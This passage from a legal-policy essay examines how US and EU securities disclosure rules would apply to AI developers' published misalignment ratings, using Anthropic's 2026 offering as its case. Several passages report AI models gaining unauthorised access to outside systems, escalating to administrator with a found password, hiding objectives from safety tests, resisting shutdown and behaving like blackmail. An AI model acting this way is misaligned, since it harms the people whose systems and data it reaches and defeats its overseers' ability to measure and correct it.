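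Other appeals courts recognise a limited duty to update. Lawyers often cite the First Circuit's *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990) for it, which is odd because Polaroid won. The company had launched Polavision, an instant home-movie system that sold badly, and shareholders persuaded a jury that it should have revealed more about the product's troubles. The full appeals court threw out the verdict, but wrote that a true statement may have "a forward intent and connotation upon which parties may be expected to rely", and that a change may then call for further disclosure.

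The Third Circuit's *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997) is better support for a duty to update earlier statements. Quaker had told investors that its guideline was to keep debt in the upper 60% range of total capital. It left the guideline in place while negotiating to buy the drinks company Snapple, a deal that would raise the figure to about 80%. The court let the shareholders' claim over the guideline proceed. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and would probably hear a suit against Anthropic, has not clearly settled whether the duty exists.

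Several of Anthropic's revisions in 2026 look like corrections, so this dispute wouldn't affect them. The July 30 post explained past events, and Anthropic later decided the explanation was wrong. The February risk report listed real-time weapons filters among the company's protections when the filters were not running on contractors' conversations. Anthropic wasn't yet listed, but Rule 10b-5 also applies to sales of shares in private companies. An investor would still have had to show intent or recklessness, which is difficult when a company finds its own mistake and publishes it.

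The misalignment rating is harder to classify. "Very low" partly described the models Anthropic had in February and partly forecast what they would do. If the risk rose afterwards because the company built more capable models and gave them more freedom, the February rating was true when made, and only a duty to update could require the company to disclose the change. If the February tests had missed existing misalignment, the rating looks more like an error. The incident from January 2026 that Anthropic found in August supports the second view, though the company might have kept the same rating had it known. An investor's lawyers would call the August change a correction, the company's lawyers would call it an update, and both would have some evidence.

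A coverage date makes a duty to update less likely. By stating that a report is complete only up to July 15, Anthropic warns readers not to rely on it for August. But the date doesn't excuse a mistake about how things stood on July 15.

### When an opinion misleads

A developer could also argue that a rating is only its opinion, and that an honest opinion can't be false. The Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in the registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug companies, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

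Justice Kagan's opinion held that a sincere belief does not become an untrue statement of fact because it proves mistaken. But a stated opinion can contain a false supporting fact. If a television maker says it believes its sets have the best picture because it uses a patented technology, and it doesn't use that technology, investors can sue. An opinion can also mislead if the company omits facts about its basis. Someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will expect the company to have made a sensible inquiry. The statement could mislead if the company had never consulted a lawyer, or if it knew that the government took the opposite view.

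But the Court also said that a company doesn't have to disclose every fact against its opinion, because investors understand that people form opinions by weighing conflicting facts. Although *Omnicare* concerned registration statements, lower courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

By this reasoning, a rating of "very low" implies that the developer has tested its models with methods it has good reason to trust. In its review of the February report, METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. It worried that the results were weaker because models had recognised tests, and it noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. One reviewer's disagreement wouldn't make Anthropic's opinion misleading, particularly as METR made that disagreement public. But a "very low" rating could be misleading if the developer's own testers had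 reported that their methods couldn't detect the problem and the company published the rating without mentioning this.

The public sentence on automated research in Anthropic's August report comes closer to being a half-truth, because it left out the company's private doubts. Those doubts concerned a threshold that the company itself had set, which weakens a possible reply that the sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate and that any sensible reader would allow for error.

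The July 30 post has a different weakness in that its explanation rested only on what the models had written about their own beliefs, as Anthropic acknowledged in September. A company that discloses such a basis is fairly safe under *Omnicare* even if its conclusion is wrong, because readers can discount the conclusion accordingly.

### Risk factors that describe the past as a possibility

Risk factors mostly describe events that could happen, so a company can mislead investors by leaving one unchanged after the event has occurred. The best-known decision concerns Alphabet, Google's parent company. In March 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data to outside developers for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports stated that its risk factors,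 which included warnings about privacy failures, had not materially changed. The public learned of the fault from the *Wall Street Journal* in October.

In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders' claims against Alphabet over a Google+ privacy bug proceed, holding that a warning about risks that have not yet materialised can mislead if some of them already have. Google had fixed the bug before the quarterly reports came out, but the court didn't think that was decisive, because the business depended on users' trust. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle. A developer that had quietly fixed a missing safeguard would have the same problem if it kept warning investors that its safeguards might fail.

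In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business and reputation, though it had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. The SEC accused Facebook of presenting the misuse as hypothetical, and the company paid $100 million in 2019 to settle. Shareholders sued separately.

Facebook argued that it had warned of harm to its business, which had not occurred by the time of the report. In 2023 a Ninth Circuit panel rejected this argument, with one judge dissenting on the point. The majority reasoned that the improper access had already happened, so describing it as a possibility could mislead even if it had not yet harmed the company. The Supreme Court took Facebook's appeal and heard argument in November 2024, but dismissed the case later that month without deciding it. The Ninth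 Circuit's decision stands, and other appeals courts remain free to disagree.

Some courts had already disagreed. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, after shareholders complained that it had described food-safety problems in China as a risk when suppliers' chicken had already failed tests. The court thought a reasonable investor was unlikely to infer anything about the present from a warning about the future. The Third Circuit took a middle position in 2017. Globus Medical, which makes spinal implants, had warned that losing a distributor could reduce its sales when it had already dropped one. The court found no deception because the warning was about a fall in sales, and shareholders hadn't shown that sales had started falling by then.

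Under the Third Circuit's approach, when a risk factor becomes outdated depends on the event it warns of. "Our models could gain unauthorised access to other companies' systems" becomes outdated after the first break-in, while "Unauthorised access by our models could damage our business" may remain accurate until customers start to leave. In the Ninth Circuit, both sentences could mislead after the first break-in.

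Later rulings have not resolved the disagreement. In August 2025 the Second Circuit revived part of a suit against Peloton, the exercise-bike company. Peloton had warned that it might end up with too much inventory, and shareholders alleged that it already had too much.

### The SEC's cybersecurity cases

Four companies settled with the SEC in October 2024 over how they had described the effects of the SolarWinds hack. Hackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds software that many large organisations used to manage their networks. Unisys, an IT company, paid $4 million. According to the SEC, it had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that attackers had taken gigabytes of its data in two intrusions. Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast each paid about $1 million for describing their intrusions too vaguely or playing them down. Two of the five commissioners dissented,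 accusing the agency of judging the companies in hindsight.

The SEC had less success against SolarWinds itself, which it sued in 2023 along with the company's head of information security. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about risk factors. He found that SolarWinds had warned investors about cyberattacks severely enough, and that two customers' reports of suspicious activity did not oblige it to revise the warning. The company hadn't yet worked out that the reports were part of something larger. A developer that has seen two unexplained incidents but doesn't yet know whether they show misalignment could rely on the same reasoning.

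The claim that survived concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which described strong password and access controls while employees were writing to each other that the controls were poor. The statement was not a securities filing and was written mainly for customers, but Judge Engelmayer allowed the fraud claim because investors could read it too. The statement is the closest parallel in these cases to a system card or risk report. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

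### Stricter liability for a share offering

Companies have less room for silence when they sell shares to the public. Section 11 of the 1933 act, which requires no proof of intent, bars a registration statement from omitting a material fact "required to be stated therein". This wording, which the Supreme Court contrasted with Rule 10b-5 in *Macquarie*, covers pure omissions if some rule required the missing information. Item 303 and Item 105 are two such rules. Item 105 calls for the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky.

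Courts judge a registration statement, the main part of which is the prospectus that buyers receive, as of the date it took effect. Evidence the company already had in November can make a November prospectus false, but evidence from December can't. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit revived a suit over the 2021 share offering of Robinhood, a trading app. Shareholders alleged that the company had left out a decline in its business since the last period covered by its figures. The trial judge had required an "extreme departure" from the published results, but the appeals court rejected that test in favour of ordinary materiality. A coverage date would therefore be little help in a prospectus, because a company can't exclude important news by choosing an earlier cut-off.

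The law limits what investors can recover. For a buyer who still holds the shares when the suit begins, the basic formula is:

$$\text{damages per share} = \min(\text{price paid},\ \text{offering price}) - \text{value when the suit begins}$$

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If the price had fallen to $60 when investors sued, they could recover at most $23 a share, or around $22.5 billion for the whole offering. Someone who paid $97 on the first day would have lost $37 but could claim only $23. Anthropic could reduce the total by proving that part of the fall had other causes, such as a general drop in technology shares. Investors also have to trace their shares to the faulty registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling other shares into the same market.

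In 1995, Congress created a "safe harbour" that protects some forecasts. Investors can't win a private suit over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. Under the same law, the safe harbour creates no duty to update a forecast.

The protection has large gaps for a developer's risk rating. It doesn't apply to an initial public offering, or to statements a company made before it had to file regular reports with the SEC, so Anthropic can't use it for its October prospectus or its August risk report. It also doesn't bind the SEC. The definition of a forward-looking statement mainly covers financial projections, management's plans and the assumptions behind them, and a judgment about catastrophe doesn't fit it well. Statements about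 the present or past get no protection. In a 2015 case about the audio company Harman, the D.C. Circuit held that a warning isn't meaningful if it misleads investors about what has already happened. Anthropic could still argue, under an older, judge-made doctrine, that the prospectus's warnings were specific enough to make any optimistic statement in it immaterial.

### What Anthropic told investors

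Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The filing mixes warnings about the future with admissions about the past. For example, Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). A careful lawyer would choose this wording after the Alphabet and Facebook decisions.

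*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the misalignment passages in the most detail. The table lists the main admissions and warnings from these four accounts next to what Anthropic had found in its own assessments.

| Subject | What the prospectus admits | What the prospectus warns of | What Anthropic had already found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | Four models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | The behaviour was more severe than anything in its earlier system cards |
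| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives | The ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" | Audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe |
| Safeguards | People or models have circumvented some of them | They "may fail to operate as intended" | Weapons filters had not run on 133 million contractor conversations |
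| Automated research | Models write a large and growing share of the code and do more of the research | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | AI had perhaps already doubled the pace of its research |

Anthropic's case is strongest in the first row. Mills reports that the filing describes in some detail an incident in which a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and saw a person's private information. An investor who read this could hardly think that unauthorised access was hypothetical. The filing also discloses that AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

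The second and third rows are weaker. If Anthropic had already become less able to measure alignment by October, "may decline" understated the problem. The company could answer that its audits had missed a situation they never tested, which is different from a decline. On safeguards, the filing reports past circumvention but says only that safeguards "may" fail to operate, although the filters had already failed to run on those conversations for almost a year. A description of the gap elsewhere in the filing would cure this. Even without one, the August report had made the gap public, so a court might find that disclosing it in the filing would have added little to what investors could already learn.

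Reactions to the risk factors differed. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this kind of transparency was one of the strengths of US capital markets, and Mills called the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had downplayed the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He complained that the filing treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem and mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

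His point about grammar has some legal importance. The key sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". It reports that people are worried but doesn't give the company's own estimate of the danger, so it would still be true if Anthropic became much more pessimistic. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. A shareholder's lawyer would probably show a jury both that figure and Anthropic's rating of "low" for its own models, although the two aren't comparable because Amodei's figure concerns AI in general.

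### Would a new rating make the prospectus misleading?

If Anthropic raises its misalignment rating again in February 2027, the new rating would not directly contradict any of the prospectus passages that reporters quoted, because none of them contains a rating. A company that has warned investors about human extinction has also, in a sense, warned them about everything less serious. Judge Engelmayer's decision in the SolarWinds case would support Anthropic.

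The reasons for the new rating could cause Anthropic more trouble than the rating itself. If the February report shows that staff had lost confidence in another important test before the offering, investors could use the report as evidence in a section 11 claim that the prospectus should have disclosed this. If staff lost confidence in December, after the offering, section 11 wouldn't apply, and investors would have to rely on Rule 10b-5 and the disputed duty to update.

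One sentence in the filing looks more open to legal challenge than the rest. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models in the four incidents pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion in September, but by then it had also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently, with access to a wider range of transcripts. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, so it would have ended by about early November unless they extended it.

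If METR had shown Anthropic contrary evidence before the registration statement took effect, Anthropic would have needed to amend the sentence "we found no evidence." If METR found the evidence later in the old transcripts, the sentence would remain literally true of Anthropic's own search. But investors would reasonably have taken it to mean that a competent search had found nothing because there was probably nothing to find. Because the sentence describes past events, investors would most naturally claim a breach of the duty to correct, which even the Seventh Circuit accepts.

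Anthropic will have to revisit this wording for its first annual report, which is due by the end of March 2027 if its financial year ends in December. The risk factors in that report will be new statements, so after a higher rating in February the company couldn't safely copy the October text. However, the new rating and the old risk factors could both be public for up to six weeks, and no rule clearly requires the company to revise the risk factors sooner.

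At least some investors would probably notice a difference. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports that the city's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to delay the offering because of growing concerns about safety and security.

### The advantage of publishing no rating

These rules leave a company that explains itself worse off than one that doesn't. Suppose three listed developers have equally capable models and the same internal evidence. The first publishes a rating of "very low" and describes the tests behind it. The second writes only that it takes safety seriously. The third publishes only a general risk factor on the subject. All three then discover that their tests can't detect a serious kind of misalignment.

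The public already knew the most about the first developer, yet that developer may also have the most to disclose. It may have to correct a false statement about its tests, revise an opinion whose basis has failed and, in some courts, update a forecast. The second faces much less legal risk, because courts usually treat a phrase such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The third has made a pure omission, and after *Macquarie* investors can't sue over that under Rule 10b-5(b).

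In the SolarWinds case, the company's mandatory risk factors survived the judge's review, but it stayed in court for another 16 months over a document it had published voluntarily. Similarly, Anthropic has published a dated rating and pages of reasoning that an investor can compare with later events, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no regular report of this kind. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies only once a developer has said something.

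A developer cannot always stay silent. If it sells shares to the public, it must describe its material risks or face liability under section 11, and the SEC can act against a listed company that leaves required information out of its annual report. But a developer can satisfy these rules with a general warning that models may behave in unintended ways, which stays as accurate after a bad discovery as before. A developer that wants to publish more can reduce its legal risk by dating each rating, stating how confident it is and listing the tests it relied on. It would still have more to correct than a competitor that had published no rating.

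## Current reports: the triggering event and the deadline

A listed company must report some events within days, even if it has never said anything about the subject before. Form 8-K, the current report, lists these events. They include signing an important contract, going bankrupt, changing auditors and losing a chief executive, but the form doesn't require a company to report other events just because investors would find them important. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) counts 32 items in all. A company can use one of them, Item 8.01 ("Other Events"), to report any news it likes, but doesn't have to. No item requires a company to report a change in its view of how dangerous its products are.

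A company usually has four business days to report an event on Form 8-K. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2017) explains that the count starts on the first business day after the event, so a company has until Friday to report a Monday event. A few items have their own timetables. The four-day deadline dates from a 2004 reform, and companies can't extend it by asking for more time, according to FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*.

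The two items closest to a revised misalignment assessment are Item 1.05, which covers cybersecurity incidents, and Item 4.02, which covers accounts that investors should stop relying on. Both depend on a judgment by the company, so the SEC softened the consequences of filing late. Lynn (2023) notes that missing the Item 1.05 deadline doesn't by itself expose a company to a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5. The same is true when a company files its own non-reliance notice late under Item 4.02. The SEC can still penalise a late report, and neither protection covers a misleading one.

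### Item 1.05: cybersecurity incidents

Companies seldom know on the first day how serious a cyberattack is. Under Item 1.05, in force since December 2023, the deadline therefore runs from a decision by the company and not from the attack:

1. The company discovers an incident and decides whether it is material, using the Supreme Court's definition. It must do this "without unreasonable delay", in the words of an instruction that Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* quotes.
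2. If the incident is material, the company files a report within four business days of deciding so.
3. The report describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company.
4. If the company doesn't know some of this yet, it says so in the report, and files an amendment within four business days of finding out.

The first step has no fixed length. The SEC expected that most companies would be unable to judge materiality on the day they discovered an incident. But an ongoing investigation doesn't justify holding back the report, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said a delay would be unreasonable if, for example, a board committee deliberately put off the meeting at which it would decide whether the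 incident was material.

Staff guidance from the SEC (2017), which the agency has since updated, closes some other ways to avoid disclosure. A company that pays a ransom and gets its data back must still decide whether the attack was material. It must also consider whether several related incidents were material together, even if none was on its own. An AI developer that kept finding small failures of the same kind would face a similar question about whether they were material together.

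A company can postpone a report only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Requesting a postponement doesn't pause the deadline. According to the National Law Review, the first postponement lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add up to 30 more and, in extraordinary circumstances, a final 60. After those 120 days, only the SEC can allow more time. A rule for misalignment would need a similar provision, because a report of how a model got past its safeguards might help someone else do the same.

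Item 1.05 would probably not have covered the four incidents that Anthropic found in 2026, even if it had already been a listed company. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's own information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. When a developer's model breaks into someone else's network, a listed victim may have to file a report if the damage is material. The developer has no such duty unless its own systems or data were also at risk. A model that escaped from its test environment into the developer's internal network would fit the definition much better.

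### What companies have filed under Item 1.05

By early 2025, 26 companies had reported an incident under the item, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). The median report came 4.5 business days after the company detected the incident, and the average was 7.88 days. Nearly half of the companies filed within four business days of detection, although the rule would have let them take longer to decide whether the incident was material.

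The speed came partly from companies that filed before deciding whether an incident was material. Many early reports stated that the incident had not had a material effect on the company's finances, which made it unclear why they were filed under the item for material incidents. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), the head of the SEC's corporate finance division, asked companies in May 2024 to use Item 8.01 instead if they had not yet judged an incident's materiality or had judged it immaterial. The statement isn't binding, and a company that follows it must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material.

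Companies responded at once by moving most of their cyber incident reports to the voluntary Item 8.01, and the reports seem to have stayed there. Seventeen companies had used Item 1.05 before the statement, and nine did so in the rest of 2024. The number using Item 8.01 for cyber incidents rose that year from six before the statement to 28 after it. Dolphin and colleagues had a language model label nearly 293,000 Form 8-K filings from January 2022 to June 2026. It found 309 about cybersecurity incidents, 48 of which used Item 1.05. Even after that item took effect, about two thirds of the incidents appeared under other items. These counts are approximate, since a stronger model judged about 73% of the labels correct.

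Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies reported incidents quickly but gave only the bare minimum of detail. Of the 26 companies Debevoise studied, seven identified a material impact in their first report and two more did so in an amendment. Half of the companies amended their reports. One first blamed a foreign state for the attack, then corrected this to a criminal group, much as Anthropic had to change its first explanation of its own incidents.

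In 2024, the SEC's staff questioned AT&T's use of Item 1.05 to report that hackers had stolen phone and text-message records for nearly all of its customers. AT&T said in the filing that it had not determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to affect its finances materially. The staff rejected AT&T's position that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe. On that reading, Item 1.05 is a poor model for events that are important mainly as evidence, because a near miss may greatly change a developer's view of its models without costing it any money.

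A fast report can also be false. After a cyberattack, the bank Flagstar told investors in January 2021 that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information." The SEC alleged that Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' data. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in 2024 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also faulted the bank's procedures for not specifying who should judge materiality or how to record the judgment. An AI developer would need to specify both before any deadline could work.

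It is less clear whether investors care about these reports. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, examined 54 filings under Item 1.05 from 36 companies. Share prices fell by 3.07% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while those in larger companies gained 0.43%. Block didn't adjust for movements in the wider market, and seems to have counted some amendments as new incidents. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the market would treat a report from a company the size of Anthropic.

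The item's future is uncertain. SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against it in 2023. Banking and securities industry groups have since petitioned the agency to rescind it, and the SEC has posted the responses on its *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page. As of early December 2026, the agency did not appear to have acted on the petition, so the item still seemed to be in force.

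The SEC is also considering changes to regular reports. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, invited comments by April 13 on how to stop the agency's rules from compelling immaterial disclosure (Atkins, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). The SEC has also proposed letting companies report their results every six months instead of every quarter (WilmerHale, *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition*, 2026). If it adopts that proposal, an outdated statement could stand for longer before the next regular report.

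### Item 4.02: non-reliance notices

Item 4.02 applies when a company no longer stands behind something it has published, which is closer to a revised assessment than a cyberattack is. The company must file within four business days after its board, a board committee or an authorised officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on earlier financial statements because of an error. In the notice, the company gives the date of the conclusion, identifies the statements, briefly describes the facts as it knows them, and says whether it has discussed the matter with its auditor.

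The current report doesn't have to include the corrected figures, which may take months. The rule lets the company withdraw the old numbers before it has new ones. Separating withdrawal from correction is probably the most useful idea securities law offers for misalignment assessments, because the first sign that an assessment is wrong usually comes well before anyone can produce the correct one.

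An auditor can also trigger the deadline. If the auditor tells the company that it should act to prevent reliance on an earlier audit report, the company must disclose this within four business days, even if it disagrees. The company must also show the auditor its filing, request a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the filing, and publish the letter.

A company can report most Form 8-K events in a regular report instead, if it files that report within the four days. The SEC makes an exception for non-reliance notices and changes of auditor, which always need a separate Form 8-K.

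Item 4.02 applies only to errors, which accountants distinguish from changes of estimate. Suppose a company expected 2% of its customers not to pay, but 4% didn't. If it overlooked records that it already had, the old accounts contained an error. If the economy got worse afterwards, the company changes its estimate from then on and leaves the old accounts as they were. Courts draw a similar line between correcting a statement and updating it, and Anthropic's revisions would divide in much the same way.

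The second limit is that the text of Item 4.02 doesn't require a company to reach its conclusion without unreasonable delay, and companies have a reason to be slow. *Stock Price Reactions to Item 4.02 Disclosures in SEC Form 8-K Filings*, an analysis of more than 8,000 notices from 2004 to 2023, found that share prices fell after a notice and that the losses grew over time. A company can also decide that the error was too small to make the old accounts unreliable, and correct it in the next regular report without a notice. That decision is often correct, but the company has an interest in making it.

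### The European duty to publish inside information

The European Union imposes a general duty to disclose rather than a closed list of triggering events. Under its Market Abuse Regulation, a company with securities on an EU market must publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". Inside information is precise, not yet public, and would be likely to significantly affect the price of the company's securities if published. A Nasdaq listing alone doesn't bring Anthropic under this rule, but listing shares or bonds in the EU would.

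A duty this broad makes it hard to know when to disclose during a long process. In May 2005, Jürgen Schrempp, the chief executive of the carmaker Daimler, began discussing his early departure with the chairman of the supervisory board. Daimler announced the departure on July 28, after the board had agreed to it. An investor who had sold shares in the meantime sued, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a step toward an event can itself be inside information.

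The court also held that a future event counts only if there is a realistic prospect of it happening, however large its effect on the share price would be. In the United States, under *Basic*, a very large loss can make up for a low probability. So although the European duty to publish is wider, its test for future events is less suited to unlikely catastrophes. A company could still have to publish a changed assessment even if the disaster it concerns remains very unlikely, because the change has already happened.

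Since June 5, 2026, companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, only the final event, as soon as possible after it happens. Until then they must keep the steps confidential, and they must publish the information if it leaks. The ban on insider trading still covers the steps. For a company investigating whether its model is misaligned, the final event would presumably be when someone with the authority to accept the findings accepts them. The change makes the date much easier to identify, but the public learns nothing during the investigation, which may be most of the process.

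A company can delay publishing even the final event to protect its legitimate interests, such as a negotiation in progress. But the 2026 reform allows this only if the information does not contrast with the company's latest public statement on the same subject. A developer whose website describes the risk as "very low" would therefore find it hard to justify holding back a final decision that the risk was higher. The condition makes the deadline stricter when a public statement is outdated, and a rule for misalignment assessments should do roughly the same.

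### A proposed item for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05. As in the rest of their proposals, the trigger would be an effect on the business. A model setting the wrong prices for loans would count, as would the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depended on. They state that a change in a model is not enough, so a change in its developer's view of the model would not be enough either.

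They also propose a new section on AI in annual reports, and SEC guidance on which developments a company's lawyers should review. The guidance would list warning signs, such as an unusual rise in the rate at which users get around a model's restrictions, or a change in safeguards that is likely to affect how often the model produces harmful output. These signs wouldn't trigger a report by themselves, but would at least make the company consider whether it had to file one. Some of them are similar to the evidence used in a misalignment assessment.

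Strauss and colleagues mainly argue that companies use Form 8-K for good news about AI. They collected 7,856 filings mentioning AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. About two thirds of the filings that a language model could classify were positive in tone, and few dealt with safety. Companies reported most effects of AI under the voluntary Item 8.01, which Strauss and colleagues take as a sign of confusion about where such news belongs.

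They also think the cybersecurity rule has improved reports by making them more timely and easier to compare. The evidence for timeliness is stronger than the evidence for comparability. If companies still report two thirds of cyber incidents outside the item meant for them, an AI item might collect only a minority of AI incidents.

The SEC's leadership opposes new items of this kind. In December 2025 the agency's Investor Advisory Committee recommended standard AI disclosures, including how boards oversee AI and how it affects the business. Atkins and the two other commissioners responded sceptically, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* (2026). Uyeda warned against using securities law as "a backdoor attempt to regulate AI", and Peirce asked why companies that use AI in different ways should all have to describe it the same way. In a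 speech on March 4, 2026, Atkins argued that companies should disclose AI developments under the same materiality standard as everything else. If every new technology led to new requirements, he said, investors would get a morass of information that hid more than it revealed.

This argument is reasonable for annual reports, which already have to cover material risks of any kind, but weaker for current reports. Materiality alone doesn't oblige a company to disclose something between regular reports, and Form 8-K requires disclosure only of the events listed in its items. If no item covers a changed assessment, a company can follow the existing principles and still tell investors nothing about the change for months.

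An item that doesn't mention AI would meet part of Atkins's objection. A company that had published a safety assessment of any product, whether a medicine, an aircraft or a model, would have to announce when it no longer stood by that assessment. Investors wouldn't need a new checklist for each technology. Uyeda might still object, with some reason, that the purpose was to regulate safety.

### A non-reliance notice for safety assessments

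A notice of this kind could follow Item 4.02 with a few changes. The right-hand column below is a sketch, not an existing proposal.

| | Item 4.02 | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| What the company withdraws | Financial statements | A published rating, or an important claim behind it |
| Reason | An error | An error, or new evidence because of which the company would not publish the same claim today |
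| Who decides | The board, a board committee or an authorised officer | The officers who approved the assessment, or the board |
| Who else can force a notice | The auditor | An outside reviewer of the assessment |
| When the clock starts | When the company reaches its conclusion | The same, but the company must reach it without unreasonable delay |
| Deadline | Four business days | Four business days |
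| Replacement | Later | Later, by a date given in the notice |

The notice would identify the document and the exact claim, give the date of the decision and describe the evidence in a few sentences. It should also state whether the risk now looks higher or lower, if the company knows, because a withdrawal alone could alarm people even when the change is reassuring. It should list the claims the company still stands by. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic could have withdrawn its explanation of the July incidents while confirming its description of what the models did. Its brief statement of August 31 came close to this.

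The two officers who approve Anthropic's risk reports would be the natural people to withdraw one, but they also have the most to lose by doing so. In accounting, the auditor's power to force a notice partly offsets this conflict of interest. An outside reviewer such as METR could have the same power, but not on the terms of its October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. The reviewer would also need continuing access to the company's evidence, because someone who reads a report once cannot tell when it has gone out of date.

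Including new evidence as a reason goes further than Item 4.02 and is probably the most disputable choice in the table. If it were left out, a developer could call almost every revision a change of estimate and never file a notice. Including it makes the developer ask whether it would publish the same claim today, which is a harder question than whether the old claim contained a mistake. The word "important" would have to exclude small revisions, and the standard could be the judgment of the reasonable safety researcher in Anthropic's redaction test.

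### Why a gradual change has no start date

The sketch assumes that somebody reaches a conclusion on a particular day. People often don't change their minds like that. Suppose a developer has published an estimate of $p_0$ for some risk, and its staff raise the estimate by a fraction $g$ every week as small pieces of evidence arrive. After $n$ weeks the estimate is:

$$p_n = p_0 (1 + g)^n$$

Suppose also that the company must file a notice once the estimate has doubled. If $g$ is 10%, this happens in week 8. But other teams might read the same evidence differently. A team that raises its estimate by 15% a week would reach the threshold in week 5, and one that raises it by 5% would reach it in week 15, so the due date could vary by up to ten weeks depending on whose estimate counts. None of these estimates rises by more than 15% in a week, so teams that compare each week only with the one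 before may never notice an important change.

A verbal rating provides no number to track. Companies also tend to decide on the rating when a scheduled report requires one, so the date of a new rating may show when the company reviewed it rather than when its assessment changed.

Form 8-K mostly avoids the problem by counting the deadline from an act that has a date. For a director's resignation, that is the date the director gives notice, even if the resignation is conditional. When the other party to an important contract gives notice of termination, the company must report it, even if it expects to persuade that party to continue. Mining companies must report certain safety orders within four business days of receiving them from the federal mine regulator, whether or not they agree that the mine is dangerous. No US regulator issues such orders about misaligned models.

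If a change has no such date, the company can usually leave it for its regular reports. According to the SEC, a company doesn't have to file a current report about a contract that was unimportant when signed but became important later. It also doesn't have to file one about a fall in an asset's value if it recognises the fall while preparing its next regular report and includes it there. Waiting a few months for the sake of a clear rule is tolerable for a contract or a factory, but harder to accept for a model that millions of people are using.

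A company can also influence the date, even in good faith. If the deadline runs from when a committee reaches a conclusion, the committee can ask for another experiment first, and with evidence this uncertain there is always another worth running. The phrase "without unreasonable delay" limits this somewhat, but a court or regulator would have to decide afterwards how long a reasonable company would have taken. For cyberattacks, it could at least compare the company with dozens of others that had filed under the same item.

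## Harms and companies that investor disclosure leaves out

A misalignment notice modelled on Form 8-K would apply only to companies that report to the SEC. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, was still a private company in early December that year. If the notice kept the reasonable-investor test, it would also cover only changes that could affect the value of a company's shares, but much of the harm from a misaligned model would fall on people who own no shares.

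### The most that shareholders can lose

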